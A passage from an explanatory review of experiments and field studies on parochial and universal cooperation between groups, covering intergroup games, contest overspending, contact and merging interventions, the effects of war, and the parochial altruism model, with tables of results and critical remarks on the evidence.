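| Experiment 2 (174 people) | 3.6 of 10 units | 2.7 of 10 units |

In two experiments, people gave less to their group when giving also hurt the rival group. The whole drop came from participants the researchers classed as prosocial because they cared about a stranger's payoff as well as their own in a separate task. These participants gave about 2 units less in the first experiment and 1.5 less in the second. More selfish participants gave the same amount whether or not it hurt the rival group.

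In both experiments, about 65% of participants gave more to their own group's pool than to the collective pool, and fewer than 20% did the reverse. But giving to the collective pool also cost participants more, because each €1 returned €0.25 to the giver, compared with €0.50 from her group's pool. When nobody suffered harm, both pools produced the same total of €2, so a person who cared equally about everyone should have chosen her group's pool, which cost her less.

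A third experiment, with 169 people, addressed much of this problem. Participants could give to the collective pool or to either of two pools for their own group, one harmless to the other group and one harmful. In one version, the collective pool returned €0.40 to each of the eight players. This raised its total return to €3.20, and giving to it cost only €0.10 more than giving to one's own group. People gave as much to their own group's harmless pool in this version as when the collective pool returned €0.25 to each player. Wanting to save money or raise everyone's earnings therefore can't fully explain why they favored their group.

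Aaldering and colleagues see their results as support for bounded generalized reciprocity over the social identity approach. People who want their group to be ahead should give more when giving also sets the rivals back, but participants gave less, which is a real problem for the idea that a wish to be ahead drives most contributions. Bounded generalized reciprocity didn't predict the drop either. In that theory, people support their group to earn its members' help and approval, which they can do equally well whether or not they harm the other group. To explain the drop, the researchers had to add the assumption that prosocial people dislike hurting others.

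In these experiments, people who expected more from their group mates gave more themselves, but they stated these expectations after making their own choices. Identification with the group was linked to parochial cooperation in the second experiment but not in the first. In the third, people who identified more strongly gave more to the harmless pool but not clearly more to the harmful one.

### A game that separates all the options

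Aaldering and Böhm (2020), in *Parochial Versus Universal Cooperation*, turned the four options into a standard game, the Intergroup Parochial and Universal Cooperation (IPUC) game, played by two groups of four. A player earns 1 for each unit kept, or can put the unit into one of three pools. The first pool pays 0.5 to each member of the player's own group. The second pays the same and also takes 0.25 from each member of the other group. The third pays 0.4 to each of the eight players. Ann would now choose the first pool, Bob the second and Dan the third. The table shows which motives each game fails to separate.

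| Game | What a contribution can do | Motives that lead to the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| IPD | Help the ingroup and harm the outgroup | Wanting to help and wanting to harm; selfishness and reluctance to harm |
| IPD-MD | Help the ingroup, with or without harm | Wanting to help the ingroup and wanting to help everyone |
| Positive version of the IPD-MD | Help the ingroup alone or both groups | Dislike, loyalty and wanting to be ahead |
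| IPUC | Help the ingroup, with or without harm, or help both groups | Dislike and wanting to be ahead |

In the first experiment, 127 American Democrats and Republicans played either the IPUC or the IPD-MD with 10 units each. IPD-MD players gave 4.2 units to the harmless pool. IPUC players gave 2.5 units to their own group's harmless pool and 3.3 to the pool for everyone, so more than half of their harmless giving was meant for both parties. Their combined 5.8 units also exceeded the 4.2 that IPD-MD players gave to the single harmless pool, perhaps because some people would rather keep their money than help only one side.

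The table shows how people divided 10 units in experiments with all four options.

| Participants | Kept | Both groups | Own group, no harm | Own group, with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaldering and colleagues, minimal groups | 4.0 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Aaldering and Böhm, Democrats and Republicans, first experiment | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Aaldering and Böhm, Democrats and Republicans, second experiment | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
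| Aaldering and Böhm, minimal groups | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.9 |

The harmful option was the least popular every time, but participants put about twice as much into it as in the earliest IPD-MD experiments. Democrats and Republicans used it only slightly more than students in minimal groups did. Even this small difference may have nothing to do with politics, because the students played in a laboratory in Europe and the Americans played online.

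It is less clear which kinds of people make which choice. In Aaldering and Böhm's student experiment, prosocial people gave more to both groups but not to their own group alone, whereas Aaldering and colleagues had found in their own second experiment that prosocial people were more parochial. People with more empathy gave more to their own group but not to both. These correlations were only about 0.2, and they seem to shift when the options change slightly. In 2025 work described by the Max Planck Institute, researchers avoided some of this difficulty by measuring altruism and parochialism with separate tests.

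### Does moral disagreement make people hostile?

Contributors harmed NPD supporters far more often than supporters of other parties. Moral disagreement is one possible reason, but the NPD was also extreme and widely feared, unlike the mainstream parties. *Helping the ingroup versus harming the outgroup* (Grigoryan, Seo and colleagues, 2023) tested moral disagreement alone by having artificially created groups play the IPUC.

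In their first main study, the researchers told 396 people either that their group mates judged right and wrong by similar criteria and the other group used different ones, or that the groups differed in their taste in art. They put everyone in "Group X," whatever moral views or taste in art they had expressed. Participants in the moral groups kept less than those in the art groups, gave more to both groups and gave more to their own group's harmless pool. But they gave less to the harmful pool (d = −0.29), the opposite of what the NPD result would suggest.

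These differences did not recur in a second study with 350 people in Britain. The moral groups gave 0.97 of 10 units to the harmful pool and the art groups gave 1.01. The moral groups gave somewhat more to both groups, 4.2 units against 3.5, but this could have been chance. Across these two studies and a pilot, the estimated effect on harmful giving was −0.14 standard deviations, and the margin of error allows an increase of only about 0.04.

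Grigoryan and colleagues suggest that the second study found no effect on behavior because participants could win real money instead of lottery tickets. A change in the procedure may matter more. Only the moral groups filled in a questionnaire about their moral beliefs before playing in the first study, but everyone did in the second. Thinking about right and wrong may have made the moral groups more cooperative in the first study, whatever they believed about their group.

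The moral label still affected how people felt. In the second study, members of moral groups rated their own group 19 points above the other on a 100-point scale, compared with 9 points in the art groups. Most of the difference came from warmer feelings toward their own group. People can evidently feel more attached to their own side without wanting to hurt the other.

In the second study, the researchers excluded 176 of the 526 people who completed it for answering more than two of six questions about the rules incorrectly. People easily misunderstand these games, so confusion about the rules is a realistic explanation for some of the harm that football fans did to fans of their own club.

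The artificial disagreement may have been too mild. Participants knew only that the other group judged right and wrong differently, and nothing depended on who was right. In a dispute over abortion, by contrast, one side's success means the other has to live under rules it considers immoral. Grigoryan and colleagues suspect that people become hostile when a moral disagreement also involves such a threat. Researchers could test this by having two groups with opposing views compete over which cause receives a real donation, then seeing whether members put more of their money into the harmful pool.

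## What does competition cost, and when do rival groups cooperate with each other?

Competition between groups raises people's average earnings when their contributions produce something, and lowers them when contributions only decide who wins. In Puurtinen and Mappes's contest, the experimenters doubled each contributed unit, so it raised the eight players' total earnings by one unit. In the intergroup prisoner's dilemma (IPD), each contributed token lowered the six players' total earnings by two units. A loyal member contributes in both games, but this raises total earnings only in the first.

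Competition between groups can create something of value or mostly determine who receives it. In a 1993 field experiment by Erev, Bornstein and Galili, people picked 35% more oranges when the more productive group received a bonus, according to *Behavior in Group Contests*, a review of experiments (Sheremeta, 2015). The extra oranges were worth something whichever group won. When two groups lobby for the same government contract, the money they spend mostly changes who gets it.

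### How much do groups spend on a fight?

Economists study competition between groups with a game that Gordon Tullock described in 1980. Two groups spend money to try to win a prize. Neither gets back what it spent, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A group that spends 60 units against a rival's 40 has a 60% chance of winning.

Suppose two groups of three compete, each player has 100 units, and every member of the winning group receives 100. If each group spends 25, one more unit raises a group's chance of winning by about one percentage point. That is worth about one unit to the member who pays, so selfish members who decide separately will stop there. But it is worth about three units to the group, so if each group instead acted as one selfish player, each would spend 75.

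Beekman, Cheung and Levely (2014), in *The Effect of Conflict History on Cooperation Within and Between Groups*, used these amounts in an experiment with students in Prague. They ruled out free riding by having each of a group's three members propose a sum and making all three pay the middle one. The proposals averaged about 50 units per person, twice the amount predicted for selfish players, and did not fall over ten rounds.

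| | Spending per group | Average earnings per player |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody spends anything and chance decides | 0 | 150 |
| Selfish members decide separately | 25 | 142 |
| Each group acts as one selfish player | 75 | 125 |
| Students in Prague | about 150 | about 100 |

The two groups together spent about 300 units per round, which was the whole value of the prize. The average student ended up with about as much as she would have had without a prize.

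Free riding, the main problem in a public goods game, limits wasteful spending in a contest between groups, but much less than predicted. In theory, neither a group's size nor its members' ability to punish one another should affect how much it spends. *Intergroup conflict and intra-group punishment in an experimental contest game* reports that groups spent substantially more than individuals, and more still when members could punish one another. Sheremeta's review puts spending by groups of four at up to five times the amount predicted for selfish players, and up to nine times with punishment.

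If each winner receives 100 units, nine times the predicted spending is 225 units per group. Two groups of four would then spend 450 units competing for a total prize of 400, not counting what they lost by punishing one another.

Individuals who compete against each other also overspend, by a median of 72% according to *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013). They may enjoy winning, want to finish ahead of their opponent, or make mistakes. Groups overspend by much more, so being in a group must add to the overspending.

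Loyalty could account for most of the difference. A player who values the winnings of her three group mates as much as her own values a victory at 400 units instead of 100. Groups of such players would each spend 100 units, four times the selfish prediction, without disliking their rivals or caring about victory for its own sake. Loyalty is a harder explanation to apply to spending at nine times the prediction. Members who would rather spend less may be spending more to avoid punishment.

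### Can the fighting stop?

Measures that help a group's members act together tend to make competition between groups more expensive. Sheremeta's review describes experiments by Cason and others in which members who could talk among themselves coordinated better and competed harder. Groups consistently chose to talk when they had the option, although they earned less as a result.

A group has good reason not to give up such tools while its rivals keep them. Sääksvuori, Mappes and Puurtinen found that groups whose members could punish free riders did better than groups whose members could not. The groups therefore face a social dilemma themselves, because each gains from punishment but all of them lose if it only makes them spend more on competing.

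Communication between groups, by contrast, reduced the fighting in several of the experiments that Sheremeta reviews, and could end it altogether. Leaders who gain from peace can also help. In an experiment by Eisenkopf, leaders who benefited from low effort persuaded their members to spend the least. Side payments and mediation have worked between individuals, but at the time of the review nobody had tested them between groups.

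A truce also achieves less than cooperation. In the Prague contest, a complete truce would have raised average earnings from about 100 units to 150. A project that triples contributions could raise them from 100 to 300, but only if people contribute. Selfishness makes a truce easier and a project harder, because a selfish member would rather keep her money than spend it on either a fight or a project.

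### What happens when former rivals can work together?

After their contest, the students in Beekman and colleagues' experiment played ten rounds of a game with two pools. Each student had 100 units per round, which she could keep, put into a pool for her own group of three, or put into a pool shared by both groups. The experimenters multiplied the own-group pool by 1.5 and the shared pool by either 2 or 3. A selfish student would give nothing to either pool, but the six students together earned the most if everyone gave everything to the shared pool.

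Some groups played the game with the opponents they had just competed against, others played with a new group that had competed against someone else, and a third set of students played without a prior contest. The experiment had 300 participants, with ten pairs of groups in each row of the table.

| Earlier contest | Shared pool multiplied by | Kept | Own group | Both groups | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
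| None | 2 | 59.2 | 7.7 | 33.2 | 137.0 |
| Against a different group | 2 | 48.3 | 10.1 | 41.6 | 146.6 |
| Against the same group | 2 | 46.4 | 15.0 | 38.6 | 146.1 |
| Against a different group | 3 | 36.1 | 5.4 | 58.5 | 219.6 |
| Against the same group | 3 | 48.0 | 7.5 | 44.5 | 192.7 |

When the shared pool tripled contributions, students gave 14 units less to it if they played with former opponents, and each earned about 27 units less per round. The evidence for the drop in contributions is borderline (p = 0.059 in one test and 0.039 in another). When the pool only doubled contributions, the difference was 3 units and could easily have been due to chance.

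The students kept most of the missing money for themselves. With the tripled pool, a unit given to either pool returned 0.5 to each member of the giver's group, so giving to her own group's pool would only have denied the other group its share. Compared with strangers, former opponents gave just 2 units more to their own group's pool and kept 12 units more. They seem to have lost interest in the joint project more than they wanted to exclude their rivals from it.

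Beekman and colleagues conclude that conflict reduces cooperation between groups, but this is true only in comparison with groups that had fought a different opponent. Students who had fought the group they were now asked to cooperate with gave slightly more to the shared pool than students who had not fought at all (38.6 units against 33.2), though this could also have been chance. Spending ten rounds with their own group may have made students more willing to contribute in general, which would hide some of the harm from fighting.

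They also conclude that former opponents respond less to a better return than strangers do. Raising the multiplier from 2 to 3 increased shared contributions by 16.9 units among strangers and by 5.9 among former opponents, and only the larger increase was statistically significant. But the difference between the two increases is 11 units, with a standard error of about 12, so it could be due to chance.

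The result fits the experiment by Halevy, Weisel and Bornstein, in which players rarely chose to do harm even after a history of conflict. After a conflict, people seem to have little wish to hurt the other group, but they may be less willing to invest in anything together.

### Who pays into a pool that outsiders share?

People often support a pool shared between groups when the groups mean little to them. Beekman and colleagues review earlier experiments in which participants could contribute to their own group's pool or a shared one. They report that contributions to the shared pool were usually higher, and rose with its return. Stronger group ties can weaken this support. Chakravarty and Fonseca divided participants by their taste in paintings and let each group chat. Participants then put a considerable part of their money into their own group's pool even when the shared one paid better.

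Real rivalry has a similar effect. In Gumen's 2012 experiment with American fraternity members, some groups faced another group from the same fraternity and others faced a group from a rival one. Members facing the rival fraternity put relatively more into the pool for their own side.

Buchan and others (2009) used this kind of game in several countries. Participants could give to a local account or to one that also benefited citizens of other countries, and the money went to people in a later session. According to Beekman and colleagues, people gave more to the global account if they or their country had more exposure to globalization. Having both accounts lets researchers distinguish people who want to cooperate with foreigners from people who are just generous. But the link with globalization is a correlation. Dealing with foreigners may make people more cooperative toward them, or people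 who already feel that way may seek out contact with foreigners.

People also differ in how willing they are to look beyond their own group. In *Prosociality in the economic Dictator Game is associated with less parochialism*, Mosleh, Stewart and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 4,846 online workers to teams. Those who gave more to a stranger identified less exclusively with their team and were more willing to vote for a compromise between teams. This conflicts with Aaldering and colleagues' finding that prosocial people were more parochial, although voting for a compromise may cost less than paying into a pool.

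Koch, Dorrough and colleagues (2020), in *The ABC of society*, found that people also cooperated more with members of groups they saw as similar to their own in social and economic success, and in how conservative or progressive their beliefs were. They recruited 583 members of 30 American social groups, including Muslims, women, Democrats and the upper class. Each participant played a single prisoner's dilemma for real money with one member of each group, and the players knew nothing about each other except one group membership.

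The term "outgroup" therefore covers very different partners. A progressive student may treat a member of another progressive group almost as one of her own, but a wealthy conservative as an outsider. Similarly, Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, studied 759 people from nine clans in four Kenyan ethnic groups and found that cultural similarity between groups predicted cooperation between them.

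Neither study assigned people to similar or dissimilar groups, so other differences may explain the results. Similar people may expect more cooperation from each other, like each other more, or have had more contact.

### Does an earlier success bring two groups together?

Cason, Lau and Mui (2019), in *Prior interaction, identity, and cooperation in the Inter-group Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the effect of a history of coordination rather than conflict. Two groups played a prisoner's dilemma against each other once. "Cooperation" here means the choice that is better for both groups, whereas a contribution in Bornstein's game helps one side and harms the other. The cooperation rate was 8% when the groups had no earlier dealings and 42% when their members had first played a coordination game together, in which players do well by matching one another's choices.

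Small changes in how much people care about the other side can produce a jump of this size. The table illustrates this by applying Chen and Li's estimated weights for ingroup and outgroup partners to the prisoner's dilemma with doubled gifts. It shows how much a player would value each outcome if each player must either pass or keep all 10 units.

| | Partner passes | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
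| Outgroup partner: player passes | 20.0 | −3.4 |
| Outgroup partner: player keeps | 20.3 | 10.0 |
| Ingroup partner: player passes | 20.0 | −0.2 |
| Ingroup partner: player keeps | 15.8 | 10.0 |

With an outgroup partner, keeping is always slightly better, but with an ingroup partner, the player does best to pass if the partner passes and keep if the partner keeps. This turns the dilemma into a stag hunt, in which two people who trust each other can cooperate without either wanting to back out. If a good shared experience moves people from the upper half of the table to the lower half, cooperation can make sense to them where it previously didn't.

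Cooperation between rival groups is still not guaranteed, because each side must expect the other to cooperate. Talking should help with this. In an earlier version of the work, *Identity, Bounded Rationality, and Coordination in the Inter-Group Prisoner's Dilemma*, adding communication across the groups raised cooperation to about 66%, eight times its original level.

Surveys after the game and an analysis of the players' chat both suggested that success in the coordination game made people care more about the other group. Players may also have learned that the other group was sensible and could follow a plan. That would change their expectations rather than their preferences, and a survey taken after the game cannot easily distinguish the two. The game gave the groups nothing to fight over, so the result is better evidence about cooperation between strangers than between enemies.

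### Does regular contact with outsiders help?

In *The evolution of universal cooperation*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2023) tested whether people give more to a pool shared by both groups when they regularly deal with members of the other group. Two groups of four played 20 rounds. In each round, a player could keep one unit, give it to her own group's pool, or give it to the shared pool. Each unit given to a group's pool returned 0.5 to each of its four members, and each unit given to the shared pool returned 0.375 to each of the eight players.

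After contributing, players met in pairs. A player could pay one unit to give her partner three, as a reward for contributions she approved of. The partner always came from her own group in some sessions and could come from either group in others.

Pairing players with outsiders as well as members of their own group raised the estimated probability of giving to the shared pool from 52% to 73% and cut the probability of giving to the group pool from 37% to 20%. Free riding did not change significantly. How players rewarded each other accounts for the shift. When they met only members of their own group, they were just as likely to help someone who had given to the group pool as someone who had given to the shared pool, but when they also met outsiders, they were more likely to help those who had given to the shared pool.

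Under these payoffs, a player earns 0.375 from an outsider who supported the shared pool and nothing from one who supported the outsiders' own pool. Contact therefore works here without making players fonder of outsiders, although players in the mixed sessions did report identifying more with the two groups as a whole.

But contact works only if enough people reward cooperation. In the researchers' model, contributing lowers a person's payoff by 1. She gains 2 from each cooperator with whom she trades help, because the help she receives is worth 3 and giving help lowers her payoff by 1. If a share *s* of the people she meets are cooperators of her kind, contributing raises her payoff overall when 2*s* is greater than 1, so more than half of them must be cooperators. If help is worth 2.5 instead of 3, she gains only 1.5 from each trade, and the share must be more than two thirds.

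In simulations with this lower value, open boundaries led to widespread free riding, while closed groups could still maintain cooperation among their own members. A group may therefore have good reason to stay closed. The simulations also produced less shared cooperation with many small groups than with a few large ones.

Tateishi and Takahashi (2025), in *Cooperation beyond group boundaries is evaluated differently*, divided 118 Japanese students into groups by drawing lots. These groups were not rivals, and rivalry changes whom people approve of. Each student could give up to 150 yen to a member of their own group and up to 150 yen to an outsider, and the experimenters doubled the gifts. The students then rated three fictional people presented as members of their own group: one who had given the full amount to both the insider and the outsider, one who had given only to the insider, and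 one who had given nothing.

When only the group whose members had received more money won a bonus, students rated the person who gave only to the insider above the person who gave to both. When both groups received a bonus, students rated the two people equally. Tateishi and Takahashi had expected them to prefer the more generous person when both groups received a bonus, as people had in earlier studies with written scenarios.

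Under competition, a gift to an outsider could lose the group its bonus, so the low rating may reflect that risk more than anger at disloyalty. The equal ratings without competition are just as discouraging for cooperation between groups, because the person who gave to both had given up twice as much money and gained no extra approval. Players in Gross and colleagues' closed groups also rewarded both kinds of contributor equally. People who deal only with insiders seem to punish generosity toward outsiders only when it hurts them, but they don't seem to reward it.

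### Can two groups become one?

Another approach is to redraw the boundary between groups so that former outsiders become insiders. Gaertner, Mann and colleagues tested this in *Reducing Intergroup Bias* (1989) with 360 students at the University of Delaware. In groups of three, the students first ranked ten items salvaged from a plane crash by how much they would help the survivors in a snowy forest. Each group also chose a name. Each pair of groups then met to discuss the problem under one of three arrangements.

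Some pairs of groups merged, and their six students sat in alternating seats, chose a new common name and agreed on a joint solution. Other pairs kept their names, sat on opposite sides of the table and competed with each other. In the remaining sessions, the students sat at separate tables under personal nicknames and competed as six individuals. About 72% of the students in merged groups said the meeting felt like one group, compared with 19% of those in competing groups.

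Merging the groups and breaking them up both reduced bias in how students rated one another. Merging did this mainly by making former outsiders more attractive, while breaking the groups up mainly made former insiders less attractive. If people cooperate more with those they like, merging should raise cooperation between the former groups, but breaking them up could remove favoritism by lowering cooperation among former insiders.

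The students only rated one another, so the experiment did not test this. It also changed many things at once. Merged groups shared a chance to win a $10 lottery, which gave them a common fate, and before rating one another they heard that they had done better than their opponents. Either could have made the students friendlier without changing how they saw the boundary between the original groups.

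Chen, Li and colleagues (2010) instead studied students' choices in games at two large American universities. They reminded students either of their ethnicity or of the university they shared, without merging any groups. Asian students who were reminded of their ethnicity cooperated more with their own group and discriminated more against others, while white students did not respond to this reminder. Thinking about the university reduced Asian students' bias in a coordination game, where helping the other person did not require a sacrifice. A shared identity may therefore make it easier for people to work together when their interests already agree, whereas cooperating in a social dilemma requires a personal sacrifice.

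Merging can also create a new outgroup. The merged groups in Delaware competed for their place in the lottery against another group of six that was supposedly meeting elsewhere on campus. The experiment therefore can't show whether two groups would have united as easily without a shared rival.

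## Do the effects hold in real conflicts, and what do they say about how cooperation evolved?

People who have lived through a war are often more generous to their own community years later. Whether they become less generous to outsiders is much less certain, because few studies let participants interact with outsiders. In Belfast, donations fell during riots, even to schools on the donor's own side. Some evolutionary theorists think that fighting between groups helped cooperation evolve in humans, but studies of living people can test this idea only indirectly.

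### Are people more generous after a war?

Burundi's civil war began in 1993 and killed more than 300,000 people. For *Violent conflict and behavior* (2012), Voors, Nillesen and colleagues ran experiments there in 2009 with about 290 heads of household from 35 rural communities. Each chose six times between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous person from the same community. The researchers scored these choices on a scale where 0 means always taking the larger payment for oneself, 50 means maximizing the pair's total, and 100 means always giving the partner the larger payment. The average score was 27.

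After accounting for other differences between communities, scores were about 1.7 points higher for each additional percentage point of the population killed. A community that lost 4% of its people would therefore score about 7 points more than one that lost nobody. Within communities, households that had suffered more violence also scored higher, but this result was borderline.

Every partner came from the player's own community, so the experiment can't show whether the extra generosity extends to outsiders. The generosity may not depend on having an enemy, either. People who reported a recent severe drought scored 11.6 points higher, although heavy rain and crop disease had no clear effect. The researchers did not account for violence when estimating the drought effect, so that estimate may partly reflect the war.

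In *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016), Bauer, Blattman and colleagues reanalyzed data from 16 studies of war. People who had experienced more violence generally cooperated more, whether they were victims or perpetrators, and the difference did not shrink with time. Most of the measures came from surveys. In Sierra Leone, for example, people from households that the war had directly harmed were 6.5 percentage points more likely to attend community meetings.

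In the studies that compared insiders with outsiders, people more affected by war were more generous only toward insiders. Eight years after the war in Sierra Leone, adults who had directly experienced violence were less selfish toward people from their own village than other adults were, but not toward people from a distant village. Children in Georgia showed the same pattern six months after the 2008 war with Russia, with classmates as the insiders. Young street soccer players in Sierra Leone who had seen more violence gave more to teammates but not to opponents.

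None of these outsiders was a wartime enemy. A person from a distant village is more like the strangers in earlier experiments whose group was unknown, so the results show favoritism toward insiders but not hostility toward outsiders. The soccer players who had seen more violence received more yellow and red cards, which may reflect hostility or just rougher play. Bauer and colleagues call the bias toward insiders somewhat speculative because so few studies define an outgroup.

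The result was different in Tajikistan, where the civil war often set neighbors against each other. More than a decade later, people who had experienced violence sent less money to an anonymous fellow villager in a trust game, especially where the opposing sides lived side by side. They also joined more local groups, whose members they could choose. After a war like this, someone from the same village may be a former enemy, so sharing a village is no longer a good reason for trust.

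### Could selection explain the difference?

Researchers can't randomly assign people to experience war, so the people who suffered most may have already differed from others. Attackers may target influential families, who may also be the most active in their community. Cooperative people may be more likely to join a local defense force. The least cooperative may be more likely to leave for good, which would raise the average generosity of those who remain even if no individual had changed.

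By a rough calculation, selective deaths could explain only a small part of the estimated effect in Burundi. If 15% of a community had died, close to the highest share in the study, and all of them would have scored 0, their absence would raise the average from 27 to about 32, a rise of about 5 points. The estimate of 1.7 points per percentage point of deaths implies a rise of about 25 points.

Selective migration is harder to rule out, because the war displaced about 1.2 million people. Voors and colleagues found that the number of attacks in an area did not predict who had left by 1998. People's trust in 1998 also did not predict which households suffered violence, though the war was already five years old by then. The main predictors of how many people died in a community were its altitude and its distance from the capital, which fits reports that the killing was largely indiscriminate.

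Even if selection played no part, these studies can't show whether war makes a society more cooperative overall, because they compare people within a society that has been at war. If a war made everyone less cooperative, but its direct victims only slightly so, the victims would still look unusually generous.

### What happens during the fighting?

Gneezy and Fessler compared the behavior of senior citizens in a Tel Aviv housing facility before, during and after the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah. The residents played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. Players rejected low offers more often during the war.

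They also rewarded generosity more in a trust game with $50. According to Live Science's *War's Cost*, trustees in peacetime returned about the same proportion whatever the investor had sent. In wartime they returned only about 25% of a transfer of a few dollars, but 150% of a transfer of the full $50. This was $75, half of the $150 they received after the transfer was tripled.

The war seems to have made people respond more strongly to how others treated them, but the amounts that players initially offered did not change significantly in either game. All the players were Israelis from the same ethnic group, so there was again no comparison with outsiders. Other changes over those months could also have affected the results.

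Silva and Mace (2015), in *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*, did include outsiders. They measured donations in two Belfast neighborhoods in May 2012, before a dispute over flying the British flag led to months of riots. They returned in January 2013, during the riots, and again that May and June. Assistants went door to door with a questionnaire, gave each of the 228 participants five £1 coins, and then held out a collection box for a nearby Catholic primary school, a nearby Protestant one, or the charity Save the Children. Participants did not know the donation was part of an experiment.

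People gave about £1.03 less during the riots than before. Donations to schools of the participant's own religion fell by an estimated £1.23, with a margin of error from a fall of £2.58 to a rise of £0.11. Donations to these schools rose again by about £1.04 after the riots. This is the opposite of what we would expect if an outside threat made people support their own side.

The evidence is thin, however. Only 49 people took part before the riots, or about 16 for each kind of box. The researchers visited different households each time, and in the final round they got a completed questionnaire at only 8% of the doors they knocked on. People may also have less to give in January, just after Christmas.

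People who felt more threatened by the other religious group gave about £0.97 less to that group's schools, but no more or less to their own group's schools. An earlier study, *Cooperation and conflict* (Silva and Mace, 2014), measured help using donations and letters that the researchers had "lost" in the street. On both measures, people who had experienced more conflict helped the other group less, but there was no evidence that they helped their own group more. Conflict in Northern Ireland therefore seems to widen the gap between insiders and outsiders by reducing help to outsiders, whereas in Sierra Leone and Georgia it seems to have done so by increasing help to insiders.

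### Could war have made people cooperative?

Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles proposed in 2007 that generosity toward insiders and hostility toward outsiders evolved together. In their model, a person is either altruistic or not, and either parochial or tolerant. Altruists help their group even though doing so leaves them worse off. Parochial people avoid peaceful dealings with other groups and provoke damaging conflicts. Each trait puts the individual at a disadvantage, but groups with many people who have both can win wars and replace other groups.

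Conquest can spread altruism if the groups differ enough in their share of altruists. Suppose altruists make up 80% of one group and 20% of another of the same size. Selfish members do better within each group, so the altruists' share falls by 5 percentage points in both, to 75% and 15%. If the more altruistic group then conquers the other and its descendants fill both territories, altruists make up 75% of the whole population, up from 50% at the start. If the groups had started at 52% and 48%, the same conquest would leave altruists at 47%, below the original 50%.

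More generally, if altruists lose c percentage points within each group, the groups differ by d points, and conquest happens with probability q, the average change in the altruists' share is

q × d/2 − c.

Altruism spreads with the larger gap if conquest happens more than one time in six, but with the smaller gap it declines even if conquest is certain.

In Choi and Bowles's model, populations swing between peaceful periods, when most people are tolerant but not altruistic, and warlike periods, when parochial altruists are most common. Such a model can describe how genes change over thousands of generations, or how preferences change within a lifetime or over a few generations. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025) reports that critics attacked the extra assumptions the genetic version needs, and that most scholars now consider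 that version implausible.

One difficulty is that d may be small, because people who move between groups carry their traits with them, which quickly makes groups alike. Silva and Mace also question the assumption that altruism always helps a group win. Recent conflict in Northern Ireland has mostly been about schools, housing and symbols, and a more united group may gain little in such disputes. These objections matter less for the cultural version, because people can adopt the habits of those around them much faster than a population can change its genes.

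### Are altruism and parochialism separate preferences?

Böhm and colleagues tested the cultural version in five studies with 1,121 people, the ones mentioned earlier through the Max Planck Institute. They describe a person's preferences as

u = x + αxᵢ + γxₒ,

where x is the person's own payoff, xᵢ is the payoff of a typical ingroup member and xₒ that of a typical outgroup member. Someone with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.2 favors her own group but still likes outsiders to do well. She is a universalist if γ equals α, and she wants outsiders to lose only if γ is below zero.

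Earlier researchers usually estimated parochialism by comparing how much people gave up for insiders and for outsiders. This method fails for selfish people, who give nothing to either and therefore look unbiased. Böhm and colleagues measured altruism with six choices that divided money between the participant and another person. They measured parochialism with the same six choices, but divided the money between an insider and an outsider. The participant's own payment stayed fixed, so even a selfish person could reveal a bias without giving up any money.

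In the samples from Germany and the United States, people with higher altruism scores tended to have lower parochialism scores, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.62 in size. The researchers count this as support for two separate preferences, since many combinations of the two scores occurred. But the scores are noisy. When the German students in the first study repeated the tests two weeks later, their altruism scores correlated at 0.66 and their parochialism scores at 0.58. Two measures of a single trait with that much noise would correlate at only about 0.62, so the observed 0.43 and 0.54 are not clearly too low for a single trait.

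Parochial altruists were also uncommon. Across all five studies, only 14% of the pairs of scores belonged to people who were prosocial and weakly parochial, compared with 43% for people who were prosocial and universalist and 29% for people who were selfish and weakly parochial.

People's choices in conflict games are better evidence that the preferences are separate. In the second study, 193 fans of Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04 played the intergroup prisoner's dilemma (IPD), where every contribution harms the rivals. In the third, 425 American Democrats and Republicans played the IPD-MD, which adds a pool that doesn't harm the other group. The table shows how many more of their 10 tokens people contributed for each extra point of altruism or parochialism.

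| Contribution | Per point of altruism | Per point of parochialism |
|---|---|---|
| Football fans, harmful pool | +0.08 | +0.06 |
| Democrats and Republicans, harmful pool | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| Democrats and Republicans, harmless pool | +0.08 | −0.02 |

Altruism and parochialism both predicted contributions to the harmful pool. When a harmless pool was also available, altruism mainly predicted giving to that pool instead. Parochialism raised harmful giving but lowered harmless giving, which would be hard to explain if parochialism were just altruism measured in reverse. But the two scores, age and gender together explained only 12% of the variation in the fans' contributions, and only 4% of the variation in harmful giving among the Americans.

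### Does conflict change these preferences?

If the cultural version of Choi and Bowles's model is right, people who experience more conflict should become both more altruistic and more parochial. The fourth study tested this with 111 men from the Nyangatom, a people in Ethiopia who regularly fight neighboring groups. Of the men near the border, where cattle raids are common, 54% had taken part in violent conflict in the previous six months, compared with 16% of those who lived several days' walk away.

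The men near the border were more altruistic toward other Nyangatom (d = 0.40), but no more parochial toward the hostile group (d = 0.07). However, 100 of the 111 men fell into the "weakly parochial" class on the researchers' scale. This left little room for a difference in parochialism, and it makes the lack of a correlation between altruism and parochialism in this sample less informative. Men who live far from the border may see the enemy in the same way as those who fight it.

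In the fifth study, 236 Americans rated the level of conflict between the two groups in each of five pairs, such as Republicans and Democrats or people who do and don't eat meat. Each participant then made the choices for the two pairs they had rated highest and lowest on conflict. They were slightly more parochial in the high-conflict pair (d = 0.14) but equally altruistic in both.

The same person can therefore be more parochial toward one outgroup than another, which the original model does not allow. The difference was small, but it is consistent with the behavior of the German party supporters, who harmed the far-right NPD much more often than mainstream rivals. Ross and Pisor (2025), in *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism*, also found that favoritism varied between two Colombian communities where Afrocolombian and Indigenous Emberá people live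 together. Where favoritism occurred, it seemed to reflect beliefs about which group was in greater economic need rather than group identity itself.

Böhm and colleagues predicted changes in both altruism and parochialism, but each of their two tests found only one. Altruism varied with where the Nyangatom men lived, and parochialism varied with how intense the Americans thought a conflict was. Nobody assigned the men to a region, so the more altruistic men may have been more willing to live near the border and fight for their group.

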